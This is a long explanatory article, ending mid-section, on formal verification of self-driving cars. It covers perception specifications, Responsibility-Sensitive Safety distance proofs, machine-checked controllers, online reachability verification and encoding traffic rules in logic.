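# Formal verification of what self-driving cars understand about traffic

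## What would it mean to prove that a self-driving car understands traffic?

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some conditions. To do this, it has to work out from sensor data which nearby objects are people and which are vehicles, where they are heading and who has to give way. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers now apply it to parts of automated driving. They can already prove useful properties of how a car brakes or keeps its distance. Proving that the software correctly interprets the traffic around the car is harder, and even defining what to prove takes some care.

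### From sensors to movement

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these into the perceived scene, the car's estimate of its surroundings. This is typically a list of objects, each with a kind, position and speed, placed on a map of the lanes. The true scene is what is actually around the car. Prediction software estimates how other road users may move over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path and speed, and control software converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

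The car then moves, which changes what the sensors pick up next. Engineers call the full cycle a closed loop. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, reduce it to four components: a sensor, a perception component that estimates the state of the system, a controller that acts only on that estimate, and the dynamics, or how the vehicle physically responds. If perception places the car half a metre too far to the left, the controller steers right, and the next image is taken from a position where the car should not be.

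Perception today relies on neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the network on examples rather than writing the rules themselves. In the older modular design, perception is one of several programs, each with its own task. That makes a failure easier to trace, but the design also has drawbacks. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute them to brittle interfaces. Developers may tune a perception program for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and the planner may receive a summary that leaves out something useful in the original image.

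End-to-end systems merge the steps by training the whole chain to drive well. Early ones turned camera images directly into steering commands, but Guan and colleagues stress that current ones are often very different. UniAD, a research system they regard as a turning point, still detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts motion, but its developers organised all of these tasks around the final plan. Some newer systems forecast how the scene will develop under different actions, and others use language as part of computing an action.

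A proof about what a car understands has to refer to something in the car's software. If a perception program outputs an entry such as "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, walking at 1.2 metres per second", a researcher can state a requirement about that entry. A network that maps pixels straight to steering has no such entry. Systems like UniAD fall in between, because they produce objects and maps, but their planner also uses internal numbers to which no engineer has assigned a meaning.

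### Testing and proof

The usual way to gain confidence in a self-driving car is to test it extensively on roads and in simulators. People test "until they've exhausted their resources and patience", as the computer scientist Sayan Mitra put it in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Testing has the advantage of working on the complete car, but a thousand runs without a crash do not prove that the car won't crash on the next one.

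A proof can cover speeds that nobody has tried on a test track. Suppose a car travels at no more than 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), reacts within half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² or harder. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs at most 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop. This distance increases with *v*, so it is greatest at the top speed, where it is about 23 metres. At any speed up to 50 km/h, the car will therefore stop short of a stationary obstacle that its software registers at a true distance of 24 metres or more.

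It also rests on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold in the world for a result about the model to hold for the car. On ice, the brakes will not deliver 6 m/s², so the algebra is still correct but no longer describes the car.

Formal verification extends this kind of reasoning to systems too complicated for a few lines of algebra. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove, which is called the specification when written in a formal language. The verification tool returns yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the model in which the property fails. In the braking example, the system is the reaction time and the brakes, the environment is the obstacle and the grip of the road, and the property is that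 the car stops in time. Formal verification has produced impressive results for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the innermost layer of an operating system) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

Several methods go by the name of formal verification:

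- **Theorem proving.** A person writes the model and the requirement as formulas and builds a proof with a program that checks each step. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, cite work in which researchers wrote several traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle and verified specific ones, such as keeping a safe distance.
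- **Model checking.** Software examines every state that a model can reach, for instance every combination of traffic light, car position and pedestrian position on a coarse grid, and reports any path that leads to a forbidden state. The number of combinations climbs steeply with each added road user.
- **Reachability analysis.** This method suits quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. From a range of starting conditions, software computes a region that contains everything the model could do up to a given time. If the region never touches an unsafe state, the requirement holds.
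- **Neural network verification.** Software takes a trained network and a set of inputs, say one photograph in which every pixel may vary slightly, and establishes limits on what the network can output for any of them. Size is the main obstacle, and Mitra and colleagues consider most realistic, state-of-the-art networks out of reach.

Each method produces a result about a model, so someone has to decide which roads and conditions the model should represent. Developers start from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which they designed the driving system. One ODD might cover city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight, with dry roads or light rain. A car with this ODD is outside it on a motorway at night, so a proof that assumes the ODD does not apply there. Engineers can write an ODD in a formal language so that software can check it.

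An operational design domain (ODD) narrows the problem only partly, because a dry street in daylight can still hold a runaway dog, a procession or two people carrying a mattress. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the variables of rush-hour city traffic, let alone model every way it might behave. Letting the other road users in the model do anything at all doesn't help much either, because the tool then reports many crashes that would never happen in practice, and engineers learn very little from these results.

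### Four abilities that someone could test

Safety engineers already use "understand" for one part of what an autonomous system does. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars*, a research page from the University of York, uses a four-step model (sense, understand, decide, act) and includes work on how the understanding step fails. Proving anything about that step requires a definition that can be checked. Here, understanding means knowing what is present, how things relate, what may happen next and which traffic rules apply. Whether a machine that can do all four understands traffic the way a person does is a separate, philosophical question.

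The list draws heavily on research about people. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems*, argued that being aware of a situation takes more than noticing it, and includes projecting what might happen next. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, use her three levels to analyse driving. Level 1 is perception of the elements relevant to the task, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is projection of their future states. They also point to a 2019 international specification, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which gives guidance on vehicle systems whose situation awareness is critical to safety.

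For example, suppose a self-driving car is approaching a zebra crossing at 40 km/h. A delivery van parked at the kerb just before the crossing hides part of the pavement, but the front wheel of a pushchair is visible beyond the van's bonnet.

Knowing what is present corresponds to Endsley's level 1. The perceived scene should contain the van, the crossing and something at the kerb that is probably a pushchair. It should also mark the space behind the van as hidden, because the car should drive differently when it can't see the pavement than when it can see that the pavement is empty. A tester can check this by comparing the perceived scene with a careful record of the actual scene.

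Level 2 includes how things relate to each other. Someone is usually pushing a pushchair, so the visible wheel is evidence of a person whom no camera has captured. The van is parked rather than queuing, which affects whether the car may pass it. The pushchair is at the edge of the crossing, and it would matter much less ten metres further along the pavement. Each of these facts involves more than one object, so a perception system could label every object correctly and still get them wrong.

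Endsley's level 3 is predicting what may happen next. The person may push the pushchair out onto the crossing or wait for the car to pass. A second person may step out from behind the van, or the van may pull away. A useful prediction is therefore a set of possible futures. Testers can check whether the set contained what happened, but they also need to check its size, because a system could always pass the first check by predicting every possible future, and a car that planned for all of them would hardly move.

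Endsley's scheme has no level for knowing which rules apply. This knowledge fits best under comprehension, since a right of way is part of what the painted stripes mean, but there are reasons to treat it separately. Rules differ between countries, including on whether a driver must stop for someone who is still waiting at the kerb. They also exist as legal texts, which researchers can translate into logic. Manas and colleagues describe such translations for motorway driving and for right of way at intersections. Rules can also conflict. If passing the van means crossing a solid line, the car needs some way to rank that prohibition against others. Manas and colleagues discuss "rulebooks" that rank rules by priority so that a planner can break a minor one to keep a major one.

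The abilities depend on each other. Suppose the perception software locates the pushchair accurately but labels it as a litter bin. That mistake makes two of the other three abilities fail too. The car does not predict that the pushchair might cross the road, because bins don't, and it applies the wrong rule, because bins have no right of way.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim "the car has been proved safe at crossings" could mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion about verified driving comes from switching between these meanings.

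The most modest claim is that the car's decision is right for the scene it perceives. For example, if the software registers a person at the kerb, the car slows down. A proof of this covers every perceived scene that the model allows, but it doesn't show that the perceived scene is accurate. The braking calculation has the same limitation. If the software registers an obstacle at 24 metres when the true distance is 18, the car may hit it even though the algebra is correct. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that control software rests on well-established technology but acts on perception results that aren't guaranteed to be correct.

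Another claim is that the car perceives the scene accurately enough for the purpose. Whether this is true depends on sensors, light and weather as well as software. It can be true while the claim about decisions is false, for example when the perception software places the pushchair correctly but a faulty planner accelerates anyway.

The most ambitious claim is that the system's understanding carries over to new cases. A driver who slows down beside a parked van because it hides the pavement will also slow down beside a horsebox, a skip or a row of market stalls. A network trained on thousands of vans may have learned to slow down wherever the pavement is hidden, or only near large white rectangles. Either rule would produce the same driving on a street full of white vans, so good performance on familiar cases is weak evidence for this claim, and a proof confined to those cases does not establish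 it either. Guan and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that learn by imitating human drivers. Once the car strays from what the human would have done, it enters situations that are rare in the training data, and its errors can compound until it leaves the route or crashes.

Correct behaviour can even hide a failure of perception. Suppose the software mistakes the parked van for a slow-moving one, and the car brakes to stay behind it. A bystander would see the car slow down correctly at the crossing. But the software's scene doesn't match the real one, and the software hasn't grasped the situation. If the van were parked ten metres further back, the car might overtake it and reach the crossing at full speed.

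### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

To prove that the perceived scene matches the true one, a researcher would need a specification for perception, and the central difficulty is writing one. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. Even for a modest image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the number of possible images has over four million digits. Those that show a pedestrian include images of people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas, in carnival costume and half hidden by vans. A specification would have to separate these from the rest by a rule about pixel values, and nobody knows how to write such a rule. Defining a pedestrian as a head, a torso and legs doesn't solve the problem, because each of those parts would then need its own definition.

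Salay and Czarnecki trace the trouble to human categories, which rules can capture only in part and which also need examples. Developers therefore turned to machine learning for perception. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and train a network until its output matches the marks. This works well enough to drive cars, but it gives a verifier very little to check the network against. A training set covers only the images in it, not every possible input as a specification would, and Salay and Czarnecki add that it may contain few dangerous situations because these are rare on the road.

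They also estimated how the gap limits the use of ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics and software. The standard's development process assumes that engineers can specify each component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method it recommends by the strength of the recommendation. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even when people can follow how the software works. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the software, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A perception network usually has both problems.

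The difficulty is confined to the step from pixels to objects. Mitra and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify lane markings by pixel colours, but easy to specify that a lane-keeping system should estimate the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Engineers have been proving theorems about quantities such as distance, speed and position for decades. If someone supplies the perceived scene and vouches for its accuracy, those older methods apply to every later step.

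## What can be proved about driving decisions if the perceived scene is correct?

If the perceived scene is accurate, researchers can prove a good deal about what a car does next. The best-known result concerns the distance to the car in front. It belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They started from five rules that most drivers would accept:

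- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another one.

### The distance to the car in front

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a response time *t* to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at rate *a* when this happens, so a car with initial speed *v* covers *vt* + ½*at*² before it begins to brake, and its speed has risen to *v* + *at*. It then brakes at rate *b* and needs a further (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* to stop. Meanwhile the front car, with initial speed *u* and braking rate *B*, travels *u*²/2*B* before it stops. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is larger than

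*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or larger than zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and travels another 55.1 metres before stopping. The safe distance between them is therefore 40.4 metres.

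This calculation compares only the places where the two cars stop, but *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains why they don't collide earlier either. Because the front car brakes harder, the rear car stays faster once it becomes faster. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end, so two inequalities, one for each of these moments, cover every moment in between. The argument fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front one, since the gap could then be smallest while both cars are still moving.

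To extend this from a single emergency to a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors define a situation as dangerous when the gap is shorter than *d* and prescribe a proper response. For the first *t* seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder for as long as the situation remains dangerous, and if it has stopped, it must stay where it is.

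The no-collision result follows by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe for the rest of the journey, the cars never touch, because a gap has to become too short before it can disappear. If the gap does become too short, the rear car is just at the limit of the safe distance when this first happens, so the proper response is enough to prevent a collision. The car follows that response until the gap is safe again, stopping and waiting if necessary. The same argument then applies from that moment, however long the journey lasts.

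The method also works with several other vehicles. The car computes its proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on how they wrote the rules. If RSS also required a driver to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and each needs room to stop. With the figures above and equal braking, they need about 131 metres between them.

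### What the proof assumes about other drivers

A following car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake, so the value of *B* is an assumption. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. An extremely cautious designer could set *B* to infinity, treating every car ahead as stationary, but the safe distance in the example would rise from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. The assumed response time also affects the distance. Hasuo cites an example with the same acceleration and braking rates but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the distance from 40.4 to 34.1 metres.

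RSS also assumes that other road users behave responsibly. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing if they all close in on it. Hasuo compares the assumptions to a contract in which all drivers follow the five rules and may rely on the others to do the same. There are no collisions if everyone follows the rules. An RSS car may still crash if someone else breaks them, but it will not have caused the crash. This is a weaker guarantee than passengers might expect from the word "safe". Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate traffic accidents, but he thinks the rules could help settle who is liable for one.

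Because the proofs depend so heavily on these assumptions, standards bodies have taken an interest in them. Hasuo highlights the work on IEEE 2846, a standard about the assumptions on other road users that a safety model for automated driving should include. A standard can make manufacturers' proofs comparable, but other drivers may still violate the assumptions.

The no-collision theorem also depends on the car's own measurements. It applies if the gap is longer than *d*, which the car calculates from the speeds in its perceived scene. Suppose the rear car follows at 41 metres and measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when the true speed is 18 m/s. A slower car needs less room to stop, so the true safe distance is 45.1 metres. The situation is already dangerous, but the software computes 40.4 metres and doesn't respond. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates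 for half a second before it brakes at 4 m/s², the rear car hits the front car at about 20 km/h. The theorem didn't apply because the gap was too short, and the software couldn't detect this from its calculation. Designers can enlarge the distance to allow for measurement errors if they know how large the errors can be.

### Proofs checked by machine

A proof on paper can contain mistakes. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems like a self-driving car, where software makes decisions at intervals while the car moves continuously. Its users describe the system as a loop in which the controller chooses an acceleration and the car then moves for a while according to the laws of motion. The loop can run any number of times.

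Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote the RSS rules for a single lane in this form and proved that cars travelling in the same direction don't collide. Their proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every cycle. Here, the invariant is that if the rear car braked now, it would stop no further along the road than the front car. Their model allows any acceleration within the RSS limits, so the proof covers every controller that respects those limits. They then derived specific controllers from the model and translated them into Python for simulation in a way that preserves the proof.

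*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applied KeYmaera X to a design closer to industrial practice. Selvaraj was working at Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software, and the example is a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h. An ordinary controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, requests an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller passes the request on if the car could still stop before a critical position, such as the rear of a queue. Otherwise it brakes as hard as it can. Only the safety controller needs to be verified, and the researchers proved five versions of it correct.

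The machine-checked proof caught an error in the third version. To avoid braking too early, the team had replaced a worst-case assumption with the acceleration that the ordinary controller actually requested. This made the formula wrong when the car stops between two decisions. Suppose the car is moving at 2 m/s, the ordinary controller requests braking at 4 m/s², emergency braking is 5 m/s² and the safety controller makes one decision per second. The car stops after half a second, having travelled 0.5 metres. The formula, however, applies the same deceleration for the full second, as if the car then rolled backwards, and gives a required distance of 0.4 metres. If the critical position is 0.45 metres away, the safety controller approves the request and the car overshoots it. The team corrected the formula by treating this case separately, and KeYmaera X accepted the new version.

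Selvaraj and colleagues found that a small modelling error can also lead KeYmaera X to accept the faulty formula. If the model checks the car's position only at the end of each full interval, it misses a violation that happens earlier. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), from the same group, examines such errors more generally. It gives conditions on the assumptions and the loop invariant under which certain modelling mistakes can no longer lead to a proof. Meeting these conditions improves the model, but people still have to judge whether it resembles the car.

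The proofs also produce requirements for the rest of the software. For example, situation assessment, the component that interprets the traffic and supplies the critical position, must report that position while the car can still stop in front of it. The car must then be at least *v*²/2*b* away, where *b* is now the strongest braking available. At 100 km/h with braking of 5 m/s², this is 77 metres. Selvaraj and colleagues prove that the safety controller works if situation assessment meets this requirement. They do not prove that situation assessment meets it, but they sketch how to verify a simple version that picks the closest object ahead. Such a proof would need its own assumptions about the sensors. The model also excludes rolling backwards, so the result does not apply on a steep, slippery hill. Engineers can write that limit into the operational design domain.

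In an earlier industrial case study of a different kind of decision, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian examined existing software that manages the stages of a lane change. They used three methods: an analysis of the software's possible states, model checking and proofs about program code. Selvaraj (2022) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, that developers need to integrate several formal methods to prove a driving system correct. Because building the models by hand can introduce errors, he also tested a way to derive them automatically from the software.

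### Verifying each manoeuvre during the drive

KeYmaera X proofs are completed before the car sets off, and each covers a particular kind of situation. City traffic has far too many situations for engineers to list. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff calculate that ten other road users and five lanes give 10⁸² distinct situations, even if every variable has only 20 possible values. Their group in Munich therefore verifies each planned movement shortly before the car makes it, which is called online verification.

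In every planning cycle, the software takes the road users that perception has detected and computes a reachable set for each, meaning every state it could reach within the next few seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 14 metres further along its lane after one second, and between roughly 6 and 36 metres after two. These regions grow so quickly that they would soon block the whole road, so the Munich group limits them by assuming that other road users obey certain rules. Vehicles don't reverse, they don't move into a lane for oncoming traffic, and they stop accelerating at a set speed. With a cap of 50 km/h, the furthest the car could travel in two seconds falls from 36 to 27 metres. If the software detects a driver breaking one of these rules, it drops that assumption for that driver and computes a larger region.

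The car's ordinary planner proposes a path, and the safety software joins the first part of it to a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. The software then computes the space the car could occupy, including small deviations from the plan. If this space never overlaps with the space other road users could occupy at the same moment, the combined path is free of collisions under the assumptions, and the car drives the first part. Meanwhile, the software looks for a new path with a new fallback. If it finds one, the car continues on the new path. Otherwise, the car carries out the old fallback, which is still safe because the check covered everything other road users were assumed to be able to do. The argument is inductive, as in RSS, but uses a verified manoeuvre instead of a distance formula.

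*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which extends the method to areas that the car's sensors cannot see, explains why a gentle fallback makes the car overcautious. Comfortable braking takes longer, so the software must predict further ahead, and the regions predicted for other road users grow. The study used a fallback deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

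Researchers have tested the approach on a real vehicle as well as in simulation. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Pek, Koschi and Althoff ran their framework on a motorway scenario from a public benchmark and an urban scenario recorded by BMW, using a computer with a 1.4 GHz processor. In the motorway scenario, the fallback took the car onto the hard shoulder. They assumed that vehicles would accelerate at no more than 8 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s². The pedestrian limit looks low, because someone accelerating at that rate from a standstill moves only 1.2 metres in two seconds, and a child running after a ball would get much further.

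In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested their safety software on critical urban situations they had recorded in real traffic. Their goal was "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This is good evidence that the safety software can make up for a bad planner. Althoff told TUM (2020), the Technical University of Munich's news service, that the simulations also showed no loss of driving performance. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, described the benefit more narrowly, saying that the software ensures collision-free travel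 "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

Precise calculations are slow, and the check has to finish while the car is moving. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), a more general verification algorithm needed 64 seconds to prove one planned path safe in a scenario with six other vehicles. The scenario represented the space those vehicles would occupy as 170 regions, one for each vehicle in each short time interval when it was present. Verification during driving has to use coarser regions, which take less time to compute but make the car more cautious than it needs to be.

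The method appeals to developers who use machine learning because it works with any planner. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions proposed by a large language model. The system computes which movements would carry out the proposed action, removes those that break the safe-distance rule and keeps a fallback ready, so the car can reject an unsafe proposal. But the reachable sets still depend on which road users the perception software has detected. The Munich framework allows for errors in their measured position and speed, but it can't compute a region for a cyclist the software has missed.

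### Turning the Highway Code into logic

Keeping a distance is only a small part of driving lawfully, so researchers have tried to translate whole traffic codes into a form that software can apply. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand. Some rules have no use in an automated car, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility. The researchers translated rules that do apply into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, for a program called RoTRA.

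The car sends RoTRA its beliefs about the situation, its intentions and whether this is an emergency. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions match and returns actions marked "must" or "should". The Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. For example, if the car reports that visibility is seriously reduced, RoTRA applies Rule 226 and returns that the car must switch on its headlights and should switch on its fog lights. The car makes the final decision, and RoTRA doesn't check whether the actions it recommends conflict.

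Junctions are harder because other people are moving. Rule 170 of the Highway Code advises drivers not to cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough for them to do so safely. For a car that wants to cross, one possible translation is:

Whenever the car enters the main road, every vehicle on that road arrives more than *m* after the car has cleared the junction.

This is precise enough for a model checker, but only because it settles several things that the Code leaves to the driver:

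- **"Large enough".** The margin *m* could be one second or three. A short one frightens people on the main road, and with a long one the car may wait all morning.
- **"Gap".** The arrival time depends on a prediction. If the other driver keeps a constant speed, the gap may be sufficient, but if the driver accelerates, it may not be.
- **"Safely".** Drivers often pull out in a way that makes someone else ease off slightly. The formula would have to forbid this or say how much braking is acceptable.
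- **"Cross or join".** A car that joins the road stays on it, so it also needs a safe distance to the vehicle behind, which RSS could supply. It may have to creep over the line to see past a parked van, and someone has to decide whether this counts as entering.

RoTRA's format would handle the rule differently. The car could report a belief such as "no safe gap", and the program would advise it to wait. The translation is then very short and easy to compare with the original, but the car has to make the difficult judgement when it forms the belief. Rule 226 works the same way. Under the Code, visibility is seriously reduced when drivers generally can't see further than 100 metres, but the Prolog version gives no distance and relies on the car to decide. Collenette and colleagues state that they make no assumptions about how a car interprets the world, and that they assume it reports its state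 truthfully.

Logic can also clarify rules that already exist as mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS gives equations for distances but does not state its rules in logic, so nobody can formally derive their consequences. It restates RSS in deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions. A car is obliged not to drive aggressively and permitted to drive assertively, and software can work out what follows from several such statements together. Other researchers use logics of belief, so that a proof can refer directly to what the car believes.

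### Is auditable reasoning the missing layer?

Ian Horrocks, a professor of computer science at Oxford, argues in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (2026) that the industry's bottleneck is now showing that a car's decisions are safe and lawful. He writes that modern systems "already perform well at perception", detecting lanes, pedestrians and hazards with increasing accuracy, and that companies have logged tens of millions of miles. The need to show that decisions are safe and lawful becomes pressing at Level 4, where the car drives itself within its operational design domain and liability shifts from the driver to the manufacturer. Regulators have little insight into why a neural network made a decision. Horrocks proposes a supervisory layer that applies explicit traffic rules to the sensor output, checks manoeuvres against those rules and records which rule led to which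 decision. Manufacturers could also adapt a car to another country by changing the rules instead of retraining the whole system.

Horrocks has a commercial interest in this argument. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung bought in 2024. The company makes RDFox, a database that reasons with explicit rules. In May 2026, it and Ignite by FORVIA HELLA announced an RDFox-based tool for car manufacturers. According to *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* (Tarre, 2026), the tool translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules, checks a vehicle's behaviour against them in simulation and in operation, and produces a record for engineers and regulators. Its makers hope manufacturers will use these records as evidence for European type approval, the process by which authorities clear a vehicle for sale. The announcement includes no test results.

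Horrocks describes a real need. Someone who investigates a crash will want to know which rule the car was following, and a chain of explicit rules shows this far better than a list of numbers from inside a neural network. His claim about perception is weaker, because miles driven measure how much a company has tested and are little evidence of how often the perceived scene was wrong. He mentions an automated car that reportedly drove into a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden, in north-west London. If the software registered the tape as a police cordon but had no rule about cordons, his supervisory layer could have stopped the car. But that layer would have had no cordon to reason about if the software never registered the tape. His argument depends on which of these happened, and he doesn't say.

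Reasoning over rules checks a decision against the perceived scene, so any error in that scene carries over into the check. The rules may expose some errors, such as a pedestrian reported as moving at 90 km/h. Oxford Semantic Technologies' *reasonable vehicles rule the road* also describes how rules can add knowledge about the relationships between perceived objects, which is part of understanding a scene. But conclusions about those relationships are reliable only if the list of objects is correct. In the earlier example of a pushchair mislabelled as a litter bin, the record would show a lawful decision to drive on.

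## How can correct understanding of a scene be written as a specification?

Perception software turns pixels into a list of objects, and engineers write requirements about that list because nobody can write a specification for pedestrians in pixels. An evaluation program usually judges the list by going through recorded images one at a time and counting how often the software agrees with labels that people have added. Because the program checks each image, or frame, separately, the score leaves out everything that involves more than one frame.

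Suppose two perception programs each track a cyclist for five seconds at ten frames per second. Program A labels her as a pedestrian for the first second and as a cyclist from then on. Program B labels her as a pedestrian in every fifth frame. Both are right in 40 of the 50 frames, so both score 80%. But A's label is stable after one second, while B's changes nearly twenty times. If the prediction software predicts different motion for pedestrians and cyclists, B's errors will make the forecast jump back and forth until the cyclist is out of sight.

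Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, argue that perception systems need requirements that cover whole sequences of frames. They add that object-tracking software can detect a wrong label but doesn't assess how often these errors occur or how serious they are. They propose Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formal language for stating what a perceived scene must look like over time.

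### Formulas about objects, time and space

An STPL formula describes a stream of frames. Each frame has a timestamp and a list of objects. Each object has an identifier, a kind, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a region, such as a rectangle in the image or a three-dimensional box. The stream can come from the car's software, from human labels, or from both. With both, an engineer can state how far and how often the perceived scene may deviate from the true one.

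Formulas can refer to every object in a frame (∀) or to at least one (∃). The time operators include "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "in the next frame" (○) and "until". A formula can also store the time at which it selects an object (@*x*), and later measure how much time has passed or compare the confidence assigned to the object then and now. The space operators can intersect or join two regions, test whether the result is empty and compute its area. Some operators combine space with time, for example by joining all the regions that an object has occupied over several frames.

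These operators can express some of the relations between objects that understanding a scene involves. In the earlier example of a pushchair at a zebra crossing, a van hid whoever was pushing it. One possible requirement is that every pushchair has a person, or a hidden area where a person could be, within 1.5 metres:

□ ∀*a*. ( kind(*a*) = pushchair → ∃*b*. ( (kind(*b*) = person ∨ kind(*b*) = hidden area) ∧ distance(*a*, *b*) < 1.5 ) )

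The formula is true if, at every moment, each object *a* that is a pushchair has an object *b* of one of the two kinds close to it. This requires the perception software to list hidden areas as objects.

STPL extends an older language, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018. TQTL can refer to objects, their kinds and their confidence across frames, so it can state that an object must not change kind. But it cannot express conditions on regions, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out, so a TQTL formula can't require a car's rectangle to overlap with its own position a moment earlier. That requirement would be useful because a car that appears to jump across the image between two frames has probably received another car's identifier.

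Checking an arbitrary STPL formula against a recording is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula. Software can check a restricted fragment of STPL in polynomial time. In this fragment, a formula may store several moments, but once it has stored a new one, it may not refer back to times or objects stored before. The checking time grows with the square of the number of frames. It also grows with the number of objects per frame, raised to the power of the number of object variables in use together, so it is polynomial only if the number of these variables is fixed. The software must also store the regions in a suitable data structure, or the checking time becomes exponential.

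The measured times fit this pattern. A formula with three object variables took 0.06 seconds to check on 25 frames with up to 5 objects each, and 20 seconds with up to 40 objects. On 200 frames from a public driving dataset, it took 47 seconds. This is fast enough for the tool's purpose, analysing recordings. Such a check covers one recording, whereas a proof would have to cover every stream the software could produce. Both first need a precise statement of what counts as correct.

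### Faults in real recordings

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested their formulas on KITTI, a widely used public collection of driving recordings. One formula required the software to classify each new object within a second and keep that classification until the object disappeared. They ran a detection network called SqueezeDet on six frames, which they treated as covering a fifth of a second. The network violated the requirement because it labelled a cyclist correctly in the first two frames, as a pedestrian in the third, and correctly again in the fourth.

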